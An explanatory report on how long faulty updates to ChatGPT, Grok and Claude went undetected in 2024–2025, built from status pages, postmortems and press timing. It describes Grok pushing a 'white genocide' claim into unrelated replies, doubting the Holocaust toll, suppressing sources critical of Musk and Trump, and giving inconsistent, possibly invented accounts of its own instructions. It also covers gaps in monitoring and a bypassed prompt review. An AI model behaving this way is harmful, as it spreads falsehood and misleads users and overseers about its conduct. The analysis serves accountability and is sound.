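# How Long Faulty Updates to Grok, Claude and ChatGPT Went Undetected, 2024–2025

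## What is a chatbot regression, and when does the detection clock start and stop?

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are hosted chatbots, meaning that each company runs its language model on servers it controls, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The company can change the service at any time, and users get the change with their next question, whether or not anyone has told them about it. Most changes are harmless or helpful, but some cause a regression, which is a drop in the quality or safety of the chatbot's answers.

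Regressions are harder to notice than outages. In an outage, the service stops or returns error messages, which ordinary monitoring software can detect. During a regression, the chatbot usually keeps answering at its normal speed, and the drop in quality shows only when a person reads the answers or a test grades them. The company may take minutes, hours or weeks to find out.

A few episodes from 2024 and 2025 left enough dated records to measure how long the faults went undetected. In February 2024 ChatGPT began giving some users nonsensical text. OpenAI traced the fault to the software that picks each next word. In May 2025 Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July 2025, after another update, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise of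 Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instructions it said had caused the posts. In August and September 2025 three bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. The bugs overlapped and Anthropic explained them together, so they count as one case.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Training gives a language model a large, fixed set of numbers, called weights, which encode what it has learned. The model works on tokens, which are words and pieces of words that software has cut from text and numbered. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the incident entry on the February fault, the model writes by sampling words at random, based in part on probabilities.

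Before that sampling starts, the service puts the system prompt in front of the conversation. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions for every conversation, such as what tone to use or which subjects to avoid. The service then has to find a machine to run the model. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how one Microsoft platform does this. A gateway receives the request, a load balancer picks a healthy server with spare capacity, and an inference engine on that server loads the weights and runs the model. The servers can differ. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and splits each model across tens of chips or more.

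The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one. Anthropic uses top-p sampling to keep nonsense out of the draw. The software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest number of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97, "Lyon" 0.015, "the" 0.01, and everything else 0.005 together. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps the first three, which total 0.995, and draws "Paris" about 97 times in 100. It adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

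Suppose that a faulty ranking routine drops the top token. "Lyon" then becomes the likeliest answer, even though the model computed everything correctly. One of the Claude bugs worked much like this. The inference stack, the software and hardware that run a trained model and turn its probabilities into text, can spoil an answer while the weights stay the same, and so can a bad line in the system prompt. By the companies' accounts, none of the episodes above involved a change to the weights.

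Users have little chance of seeing such a change from outside. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a deployed system into layers. Changes to the model layer alter the weights, for instance through further training. The system layer includes the system prompt, safety classifiers, routing rules and the tools the model may use. Surface changes include differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and model swaps mid-session. The paper defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and that the company has not publicly disclosed.

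Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine give their models dated or numbered identifiers, but only two publish a central list of which dated version a general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024 while putting successive models behind it. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the system now answering is the one described in the company's safety documents. A single rater did the scoring, although a co-author audited the evidence. The finding covers only public disclosure, so a company may still keep good internal records.

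*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of developers, whose products can break when a provider updates weights, safety policies or servers behind an unchanged address. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives a sense of how often such changes happen. Its researchers queried 189 model endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the endpoints. They asked some providers to confirm the changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Not every change is a regression, and many of the 37 may have done no harm.

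### The milestones

Seven moments matter in the life of a regression. The table puts them in their usual order.

| Milestone | What happens | Where the date usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The faulty change begins to affect users | The company's deployment records, if it publishes them |
| First outside notice | A user or journalist publishes the earliest dated report of the fault | The post or article itself |
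| Company notice | The company's staff or monitors recognise that something is wrong | Internal alerts and messages, if the company discloses them |
| Acknowledgement | The company first says in public that there is a problem | Its status page or official account |
| Containment | Users stop receiving the faulty answers, through a rollback, a fix or a shutdown | The company's later account, with user reports as a check |
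| Full fix | The company has removed the underlying cause wherever the faulty change ran | The company's later account |
| Explanation | The company publishes the cause | The publication date |

Rolling the service back to the version before the change often contains a regression well before anyone understands it, so containment and full fix need separate rows. The order of events can also vary. A company's monitors may catch a fault before any user posts about it, and some companies acknowledge a problem only after they have contained it.

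The detection clock starts when the first users get faulty answers, even if most users are not yet affected. Companies often release a change to a small share of traffic first, which engineers call a canary deployment, to catch faults before full release. Faulty answers at that stage start the clock, as do the first ones from a fault that begins small and spreads later, as one of the Claude bugs did.

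Detection delay is the time from onset until the company notices the regression. Exposure time is the time from onset to containment.

Detection delay and exposure time can differ greatly. In an invented example, a company deploys three changes at 09:00 on a Monday, one of them faulty. A user posts a garbled answer at 09:50. At 10:00 an engineer sees a jump in thumbs-down votes and realises that something is wrong, and at 13:00 the company posts "Investigating" on its status page. Staff suspect the wrong change and roll it back on Tuesday, to no effect. They roll back the right one on Thursday at 16:00, watch the service overnight and post "Resolved" on Friday at 10:00. The detection delay is one hour and the exposure time is 79 hours. Immediate detection would have shortened exposure by only about an hour, because diagnosis took nearly all the time. If the engineer had noticed the problem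 only on Thursday at 15:00 and rolled back the right change an hour later, exposure would still have been 79 hours, but immediate detection could have shortened it by 78. Timing the incident from the status page alone would give 93 hours, which is neither the detection delay nor the exposure time.

### What the records can prove

A status page is a public log in which a company reports problems with its service. Entries typically move through "Investigating", "Identified", "Monitoring" and "Resolved", and sometimes end with a postmortem, a written account of causes. The first entry shows when the company publicly acknowledged a problem, which for a regression can be long after it began. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic posted its first entry on 9 September about a fault that it dated from 5 August. Anthropic also wrote there that it had opened an incident the week before, so the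 first entry does not show when the company noticed the fault either. OpenAI's log of the ChatGPT episode likewise opens with "Investigating", and the explanation OpenAI added later gives the day of the faulty change but not the hour.

Outage studies that rely on these pages have the same problem. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected all 542 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published up to the end of August 2024. They measured time to resolve from "Investigating" to "Resolved", or from the earliest entry if "Investigating" was missing. The median was 1.32 hours for ChatGPT and 0.93 hours for Claude. These figures understate how long users were exposed because the clock starts late. In the paper's worked example, an outage on 10 April 2024, complaints about ChatGPT on the outage-reporting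 site Downdetector rose at about 17:30, and OpenAI posted "Investigating" at 17:56. The official duration of three hours excludes those 26 minutes. In 11.55% of the reports they analysed, the company posted nothing until the incident was over.

The clock also tends to stop late. The period from "Monitoring", when the company has put a fix in place, to "Resolved", when it is satisfied that the fix works, made up 44% to 83% of the recorded time, depending on the service. Containment falls within that period or close to its start. In *FAILS*, Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) built a tool that gathers such reports automatically and collected 792 of them from four providers, up to January 2025. They used the same start and stop points, so their larger sample doesn't measure detection delay either.

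Some failures never reach a status page. Chu and colleagues concede that their data are "subject to the operators' bias", though they cite earlier work suggesting that companies cannot easily hide the failures most users see. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) supports both points. It compared official and user-reported failures, using GitHub and Amazon's cloud as illustrations, and found that the two records overlapped for major failures but overlapped little when all failures were counted. A regression that affects one request in a hundred is probably among the failures on which the two records disagree.

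For most onset times, the only public source is a postmortem written by the company at fault. The company chooses which times to give and how to describe the harm, and outsiders rarely have the logs to check its account. For example, Anthropic says it never lowers Claude's quality because of demand or server load, which may well be true, but nobody outside the company can test it. Admissions that embarrass the company deserve more trust, such as Anthropic's concession that its own evaluations had failed to capture what users were reporting. Honest postmortems can still be imprecise. Anthropic dates the deployment behind one of its bugs to 25 August in one passage and to 26 August in another.

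Postmortems are also rare. Only 6.15% of the incidents in Chu and colleagues' analysis came with one, and Anthropic had published two for 141 incident reports. The well-documented incidents are probably the more visible and embarrassing ones, so their detection delays may not be typical.

User posts are better evidence of when a symptom existed than of what caused it. A dated post with a screenshot is good evidence, independent of the company, that the symptom existed by then, so it sets a latest possible date for the onset. If credible posts describe the same symptom before the date the company gives, either the company's date is wrong or something else was also going on, and the posts can't show which. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found in Microsoft's internal records that an unexpected answer could come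 from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or a user's own mistake.

Complaint counts can also miss a fault that worsens only a small share of answers. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes how the internet-measurement firm Ookla analyzed 3.7 million problems that people in the United States reported to Downdetector between January 2025 and April 2026. Ookla flagged a day as a serious disruption when a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports. That threshold suits outages, but such a fault could stay below it for weeks.

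Companies' internal records come closest to showing who notices a problem first. Chen and colleagues examined incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services, and automatic monitors caught the rest. The gap may be partly because nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. But in 14.5% of the severe incidents, which Chen and colleagues studied more closely, the service returned an invalid result without any error, and they note that users often identify and report this kind of incident.

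Ranganathan and colleagues report a better figure for a later period, April to June 2025, when automatic systems detected about 74% of the 156 severe incidents on their Microsoft platform. The sample explains much of the difference. By the paper's tally, at least 155 of the incidents produced an HTTP error code, the standard signal from a web server that a request has failed. The figure therefore measures how well monitors catch failures that produce error codes.

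Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call such failures loud, and call a failure silent when the server reports success but the content is wrong. They found a silent one while testing their own gateway, software that passes requests on to several model providers. Two processes handling the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and saved it, and the second save erased the first. Every request was still marked as successful. Pandey and Singh found the bug only because scores dropped unexpectedly on a benchmark that measures consistency across a conversation. Their catalogue is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because it has just five entries and both authors work for a company in the business. They also reserved a category for faults in the model's own behaviour, including unannounced changes by the provider, but left it empty because they found no case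 documented well enough to include.

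## How was ChatGPT's gibberish of February 2024 noticed, and how long did it last?

On Tuesday 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users answers that turned into nonsense. When one user asked "What is a computer?", the reply went on for paragraphs and included the phrase "a mouse of science, an easy draw of a sad few". *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (Griffin, 2024) took that example from Reddit. When another user asked for a synonym for "overgrown", ChatGPT repeated the word in a loop more than 30 times, according to Decrypt's *ChatGPT Went ‘Off the Rails’ With Wild Hallucinations* (2024). Other answers switched into Spanish or contained made-up words.

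Many of these answers began normally. A Reddit user quoted in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* wrote that they would then "devolve into nonsense". Digital Trends reported that some users had no trouble, and that the problem seemed to involve GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

### How a small numerical error produced nonsense

OpenAI explained the fault a day later in a short write-up. It said an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses token numbers. Inference kernels produced wrong results in certain GPU configurations, so the model "chose slightly wrong numbers" for its next tokens. A GPU is a graphics processor, the chip that runs most language models, and a kernel is a small program that does one step of the model's arithmetic on it. OpenAI did not say what the optimisation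 changed, which kernels failed or which configurations had the fault. "Configuration" could mean the type of chip or the number of chips that share a model. In either case, users whose requests went to unaffected servers would have seen nothing unusual, which fits the Digital Trends report.

Token numbers are labels, so a number close to the right one is no better than any other wrong number. If 5,000 stands for "cat", 5,001 might stand for "invoice". In a digital photograph, by contrast, a slightly wrong number gives a slightly wrong shade of grey.

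OpenAI's wording is probably loose, though. Most of a model's arithmetic goes into computing a score for every possible token, and the software then converts the scores into probabilities. An error in the scores can change which word comes out even if the list of token numbers is perfectly in order. The conversion is exponential, which makes it sensitive:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

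Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. In an invented example, the right token scores 15 and 50,000 other tokens score 0 each, which gives the right token a probability of 98.5%. If a faulty kernel shrinks every score by a third, the right token scores 10 and its probability drops to about 31%. It is still by far the most likely token, but the software will draw a different one more than two-thirds of the time, and nearly all the alternatives are irrelevant.

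Griffin and Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) both reported that observers at the time guessed OpenAI had set ChatGPT's "temperature" too high. Temperature is a number by which the software divides all the scores before converting them to probabilities. Shrinking the scores by a third is the same as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5, so the guess fitted the garbled answers, although OpenAI later blamed the kernels. A commenter on Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024) passed on a theory that the code divides by the wrong quantity once the number of GPUs changes, which would accidentally have a similar effect.

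Flattened probabilities explain the loops less well. Another commenter on the same blog post suggested that the software had rounded a huge number of small probabilities to zero, leaving only the kinds of answer that vary little. Both theories are guesses, and OpenAI's explanation gives too little detail to test them.

Whatever the arithmetic was, the errors would have built on one another, because the model computes each token from all the text so far, and each mistake makes that text less coherent. This would explain why so many answers began normally. If one token in a hundred comes out wrong, a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance of containing no error. A user in *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, described starting a new conversation and seeing it break down into random pairs of words within four prompts. Starting over removed the earlier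 garbled text but didn't fix the kernels, so new errors could still appear.

### The status page

OpenAI's status page has five entries on the incident. The version online in 2026 gives their times without a time zone, but press reports show that they are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The page lists the first entry at 23:40, which matches the times given by Gizmodo (6:40 p.m. Eastern) and by VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) (3:40 p.m. Pacific).

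| Entry | Status page in 2026 | Time in the press | Press time in UTC | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating | 20 February, 23:40 | 6:40 p.m. Eastern | 23:40 | Gizmodo |
| Identified | 20 February, 23:47 | 3:47 p.m. Pacific | 23:47 | VentureBeat |
| Monitoring | 21 February, 00:59 | 7:59 p.m. Eastern | 00:59 | Gizmodo |
| Operating normally | 21 February, 07:14 | 11:14 a.m. Eastern | 16:14 | Decrypt |
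| Write-up | 22 February, 01:02 | Wednesday night | No hour given | Decrypt |

OpenAI posted "Identified" only seven minutes after "Investigating". Its engineers may have recognised the cause that fast, which is plausible if they had just deployed the change, or they may have been working on the problem for some time before they posted anything. OpenAI wrote only that "the issue" had been identified, which may not refer to the faulty kernels.

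### When did it end?

The times of the first three entries on OpenAI's status page match the press reports to the minute, but the time of the fourth differs by nine hours. The status page, as it stood in 2026, shows that OpenAI declared ChatGPT to be operating normally 7 hours and 34 minutes after it first acknowledged the problem. The press reports put the gap at 16 hours and 34 minutes.

The later time is much more likely to be right. Decrypt quoted "operating normally" with the time 11:14 a.m. Eastern, so it was describing the same entry. Gizmodo also gave 11:14 a.m., and *ChatGPT bug caused AI to spout nonsense* (2024), an article from the Philippines, gave 08:14 Pacific, the same moment. All three reports relied on OpenAI's page, so they aren't independent, but the reporters consulted it within a day or two of the incident.

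Better evidence comes from journalists who looked at the page on Wednesday and found the incident still open. A closing time of 07:14 UTC would have been 2:14 a.m. in New York and still Tuesday night in California. Yet Fast Company's *ChatGPT is behaving weirdly (and you’re probably reading too much into it)* described OpenAI as continuing to monitor the situation "even today", the day after the fault appeared. Griffin's article, stamped 16:56 GMT on Wednesday, also gives the monitoring entry as the latest update. He was 42 minutes behind if the incident closed at 16:14, which is ordinary for a news story, but nearly ten hours behind if it closed at 07:14. Jeffrey, in *Forget hallucinations, ChatGPT has developed full blown dementia*, wrote on Wednesday that OpenAI had closed the case just before he published.

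Only the 2026 page gives the earlier time, 07:14. The gaps it lists between entries ("6h earlier", "17h earlier") agree with that time, but the software presumably calculates them from the stored times, so they don't independently confirm it. The two versions agree on the minutes past the hour, which suggests that a single time was converted wrongly. Treating 08:14 Pacific as though it were UTC would account for eight of the nine hours. A copy of the page archived between 07:14 and 16:14 UTC on 21 February would settle the question by showing whether the incident was still open.

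Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Meltdown Bug* (2024) gives a third end time, saying that OpenAI resolved the problem at 8:14 p.m. Pacific on Tuesday, within about four and a half hours. This is almost certainly 8:14 a.m. misread as p.m.

The fault may not have ended at any of these times. OpenAI wrote that it had "rolled out a fix and confirmed that the incident was resolved", without saying when the fix reached users. The fix might have reached them by 00:59 UTC, when OpenAI moved to monitoring, with the remaining 15 hours a precaution, but the monitoring entry doesn't mention a fix and complaints continued after it. Sean McGuire posted the most widely shared compilation of strange answers at 01:32 UTC, according to the time encoded in the post's number on X, and wrote that ChatGPT was going off the rails "right now". Gizmodo found that complaints were still coming in early on Wednesday morning,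 although its own reporter had no trouble with ChatGPT that morning.

Late complaints are weak evidence that the fault was still occurring, since people post screenshots hours after taking them, and McGuire was collecting other people's screenshots. Griffin quotes a Reddit user who found a garbled answer scary to read "at 2am". That would be 07:00 UTC, six hours after OpenAI moved to monitoring, if the user was on the American east coast, or 01:00 UTC, one minute after, if the user was in Paris.

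### When did it begin, and who noticed first?

OpenAI dated the bug to 20 February but gave no hour, so the detection delay cannot be computed and only its upper limit can be estimated. If the company meant the date in California, where it has its headquarters, the day began at 08:00 UTC, and the fault had been running for at most 15 hours and 40 minutes before the first status entry. If it meant the date in UTC, the limit is 23 hours and 40 minutes. On either reading, the fault could have been running for only ten minutes. The exposure time is also uncertain, because neither the start nor the end of the fault is known exactly. If the fault began at midnight in California at the start of 20 February and lasted until 16:14 UTC the next day, it ran for just over 32 hours, but the real figure may be a small fraction of that.

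User posts don't narrow the range. Popular Science reproduced a post on X from 20 February that begins "ChatGPT just broke", and Know Your Meme dates two Reddit posts to the same day, including the one about "overgrown". Without the hour, these dates don't show that the posts came before OpenAI's first entry, because 20 February lasted in California until 08:00 UTC on the 21st. In the forum thread, users complained before somebody pasted in the status notice, but they may have done so after OpenAI published it.

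Press accounts of the start are no more precise. VentureBeat dated it to Tuesday afternoon, and Jeffrey wrote that users began reporting garbled answers "sometime before 6:40 pm EST". Neither cites a specific early post, and 6:40 p.m. is when OpenAI's first entry appeared.

Screenshots from that night may not be reliable evidence of what ChatGPT produced. *ChatGPT bug caused AI to spout nonsense* presented as genuine an answer in which ChatGPT declared its hatred of humans. Know Your Meme identifies it as a joke quoting the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". Jeffrey found people on X who suspected that users were provoking the strange answers with prompts they had left out of their screenshots. OpenAI's admission shows that the whole episode wasn't a hoax, but it doesn't show that any particular screenshot is genuine.

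The best evidence about who noticed first is the word "reports" in OpenAI's opening entry, posted at 23:40 UTC: "We are investigating reports of unexpected responses from ChatGPT." The fault must have begun before then, and at least one person must have noticed it. The natural reading is that users complained and OpenAI responded, but "reports" is a stock word on status pages and could cover messages from OpenAI's own staff or from business customers. An automatic alarm could also have gone off already. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI was aware of the issue "as of" 3:40 p.m. Pacific, the same time as the entry, which establishes only the latest time the company could have noticed.

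Users may well have noticed the fault before OpenAI did, because it was unusually easy to spot. A single answer about the "mouse of science" was enough to show that something had broken. Late in 2023, by contrast, users had complained that GPT-4 was getting "lazier", and OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November. A lazy answer can look like an ordinary short one, so users had much more trouble showing that anything had changed.

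Willie Agnew, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, argued in Fast Company that the episode cast doubt on testing itself, if a small update could be "noticeably broken" and still pass all of OpenAI's internal evaluations. He spoke before OpenAI had explained the cause, and he inferred from the gibberish users saw that the tests had failed. OpenAI has not said which tests it ran on the optimisation. Since the kernels failed only in certain GPU configurations, the same model could have passed every test on one set of servers and produced nonsense on another.

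## How was the May 2025 change to Grok's instructions noticed?

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering ordinary questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the far-right claim that there is a deliberate campaign to kill white farmers there. A South African court had called the claim "clearly imagined" earlier that year, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* recounts that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave a figure and then discussed farm attacks. Another user asked "where is this?" under a photograph of a grassy landscape, and Grok again brought up South Africa.

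Most of the replies that journalists reproduced called the claim "debated" or "highly contested" and gave evidence on both sides, rather than endorsing it outright. Such an answer might have passed without comment under a question about South Africa, but anyone could see that something was wrong when it appeared under a question about baseball.

### Why strangers could see the fault

People use the reply bot by tagging @grok in a reply to any post on X and adding a question. The Grok account posts its answer as a reply in the same thread, where everyone can read it. People mostly use the bot to get information or check a claim, according to *Asking Grok* (2026), which examined 69,157 posts that users had asked it about.

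The pattern was easier to see in Grok's public replies than it would have been in private chats. If a fault spoils one answer in ten, a person who asks one question in a private chat will probably miss it, and one who gets a bad answer may put it down to chance or their own wording. Someone who scrolls through 50 public answers has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one bad one and will see five on average, all with the same odd theme. Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at the New York Times, came across the fault by reading public replies. "I can't stop reading the Grok reply page," he wrote in a post that VentureBeat quoted, and he attached four screenshots of answers Grok had given to other people.

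On X, Grok's answer appears below the question, so readers could see what had prompted it. People looking at screenshots of ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024 could not rule out that a user had provoked it with a hidden prompt. Outsiders could also test Grok themselves. For Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*, a reporter searched X for the word "puppy", picked a comedy writer's old post about his dog and asked Grok whether it was true. Grok answered about South Africa. It gave normal answers to the reporter's two other questions, one about a famous joke post and one about a magazine article, so the fault did not affect every reply. CNBC reproduced the fault from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025).

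However, public replies are an unreliable record because the company can remove them. By Wednesday evening, many of the faulty replies were gone, including the one about the puppy. Some replies are missing even in ordinary times. *Fact-check?* (2026) sampled requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and recovered Grok's replies to only 75.3% of them.

### The hours before anyone reported it

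xAI later wrote that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt on 14 May at approximately 3:15 a.m. "PST". California was on daylight time in May, so the abbreviation is probably a slip. Read as California clock time, 3:15 a.m. was 10:15 UTC, and read literally as standard time it was 11:15 UTC. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* took it as clock time, which is the likelier reading, but the onset remains uncertain by an hour.

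Several outlets credit Toler with spotting the fault first. Hip-Hop Wired links to the post in which he shared his findings, and the post's number gives the time. X builds the moment of creation into each number $n$, so that the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970 is

$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2^{22}} \right\rfloor + 1{,}288{,}834{,}974{,}657$$

For Toler's post, number 1922705767901114845, this gives 17:29 UTC, or 10:29 a.m. in California. The post went up 7 hours and 14 minutes after the change on the likelier reading of xAI's time, or 6 hours and 14 minutes after it on the literal reading.

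Toler was almost certainly not the first to notice, because he was reading answers that other people had already received, and some of them had complained to Grok. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes exchanges in which users told Grok that it was off topic, and it apologised and then returned to South Africa. These complaints were public, timed posts, and one of them may well be earlier than Toler's post at 17:29. His is only the earliest for which press coverage preserves an exact time, so someone outside xAI had noticed by 17:29 at the latest.

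A gap of six or seven hours is still surprisingly long for a fault this conspicuous. The change went in during the middle of the night in California, but it was already early morning in New York and around midday in Europe. Perhaps people complained and nobody with a large following repeated their complaints. The altered prompt may also have taken time to reach every server. A full set of Grok's replies from that morning would show which explanation is right, but X deleted many of the relevant ones.

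Two reports hint that the problem may have started before 14 May, the date xAI gave, but neither includes a dated example. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) mentions screenshots of similar exchanges "over the past few days", which Axios could not immediately verify. SiliconANGLE's *XAI's chatbot Grok just went on the fritz* (2025) also dates the trouble to the last few days. Older screenshots may show Grok answering questions about South Africa. On Tuesday 13 May, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a post claiming that a row of white crosses marked murdered white farmers, and many users asked Grok whether it was true. Grok replied that the crosses honoured farm-attack victims of all races. xAI's start date stands unless a dated, off-topic reply from 13 May or earlier is found.

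### When did the replies stop?

Press reports agree that the episode was short but differ on when it ended. 404 Media reported that Grok talked about South Africa "all afternoon" and that the replies subsided a few hours after they began. According to The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025), the bot had stopped by the afternoon, and most of the offending posts were gone. PinkNews quotes Toler as writing that X had "fixed it" and asking people to stop testing Grok in his thread, but doesn't give the time of his post. 404 Media's "few hours" seem to start when people began talking about the fault, so they leave out the time between the change and the first public discussion. If "afternoon" means any time before 6 p.m. in California, the replies had stopped by 01:00 UTC on 15 May.

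At 6:45 p.m. Eastern, or 22:45 UTC, Gizmodo updated its first article to say that X appeared to have deleted Grok's answer about the puppy "along with so many others". Ordinary users cannot delete Grok's posts. Unless a filter removed them automatically, somebody at xAI or at X, which xAI owned by then, knew about the fault by 22:45, so detection took at most 12 and a half hours. There is no known minimum, because staff could have known from the first minute.

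xAI's explanation came on Thursday evening, after the company had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The copy embedded in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* carries the date 16 May, which puts it after midnight UTC if the date is in UTC or an American time zone. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) was quoting it by 04:50 UTC.

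| Interval from the change | If the change came at 10:15 UTC | If it came at 11:15 UTC |
|---|---|---|
| To Toler's post | 7 h 14 min | 6 h 14 min |
| To company notice (detection delay) | At most 12 h 30 min | At most 11 h 30 min |
| To the end of the off-topic replies (exposure time) | 7 h 14 min to 14 h 45 min | 6 h 14 min to 13 h 45 min |
| To xAI's explanation | 37 h 45 min to 42 h 35 min | 36 h 45 min to 41 h 35 min |

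The exposure time in the table may be too short. The Decoder reports that on 15 May Grok questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, saying that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI attributed this answer to the same unauthorised change. If the date and the attribution are both right, the change was still affecting some answers after the off-topic replies had stopped, and it was contained later than the table shows. But xAI has an obvious interest in blaming one incident for both problems, and a single answer could have had another cause.

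### What xAI explained and what it left out

xAI's statement gives a time and a mechanism. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had got around the company's existing review process for prompts. xAI said it had investigated thoroughly and, as Bloomberg Law reports, reversed the change.

Outside experts had already inferred this mechanism from Grok's behavior, which makes it credible. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions. A block of text inserted before every question would explain why Grok kept giving off-topic answers. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, though he said that badly done extra training could produce the same behavior.

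xAI did not name the person who made the change, publish the altered text or mention any discipline. CNN reported that the company had blamed a "rogue employee", in an article whose opening appears in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*. Gizmodo pointed out that the statement itself stops short of saying an employee did it, and speculated that Musk might have been responsible, while conceding that it had no proof.

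xAI's account also omits when staff noticed the fault, how they noticed it and when they restored the prompt, and these omissions matter more for timing the incident. An internal alarm might have gone off at 3:20 a.m. and been ignored for hours, or staff might equally have learned of the problem from Toler's thread. The account is consistent with both possibilities, which call for different remedies.

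### Grok's statements about its own instructions

Many people asked Grok what had happened. It told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to treat "white genocide" as real. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) described a similar answer as something Grok had "admitted". Grok gave Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, what it presented as the verbatim instruction, including an order to bring up the subject "even if the query is unrelated".

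That text may be close to the real system prompt, since a model can copy its prompt out. But a model can also invent a plausible one, and the reader cannot tell which it has done. Grok could also draw on posts from X. Its answers to CNBC on Wednesday cited users' posts and news reports about the fault as evidence that someone had adjusted its programming, so it was repeating users' own suspicions as if admitting to them.

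Grok's answers also changed. On Thursday morning it replied to CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. A third answer, in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025), was that a "fine-tuning update" had given the topic too much weight, which contradicts xAI's explanation. Thursday's denial is weak evidence either way, because once xAI had restored the old prompt, the model no longer had access to the altered one and could not report its contents.

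Grok's accounts of its own instructions can still be useful leads. In February 2025, users on X found that Grok was avoiding sources that named Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. When they asked about it, Grok replied that its instructions were to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This time xAI confirmed the main points. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that an employee had changed the prompt without approval, and the company reversed the change. It described the employee as someone who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

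The February change was much less conspicuous than the May one because it affected only people who asked about a particular subject, but outsiders still found it first. Journalists reported that the block was brief but did not give the hours, so we cannot work out how long it took to detect or how long users were exposed to it.

### The three promises

xAI's statement of 15 May ended with three promises. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change. It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. And it would set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

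xAI published Grok's prompts within days. Outsiders can now look for a bad instruction before it has produced many bad answers, but only if the published text matches the one Grok is running. Someone who bypasses the review process might also leave the public copy unchanged. The prompt is also not the only thing that shapes Grok's answers. The Decoder cites tests from April in which Grok still avoided its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. When someone called for openness about the other ways of steering the model, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

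The extra checks were meant to prevent unauthorised changes and would not catch a harmful change that reviewers had approved. Only the monitoring team addressed detection directly. xAI said the team would let it respond faster "if all other measures fail", which suggests that in May the automated systems had missed the fault or that nobody had acted on their warnings. Staff reading the same public page as Toler could have seen the off-topic answers during the night. The company had less than two months to set up the team before Grok's next failure, in July.

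## Why did the July 2025 Grok update stay live for 16 hours?

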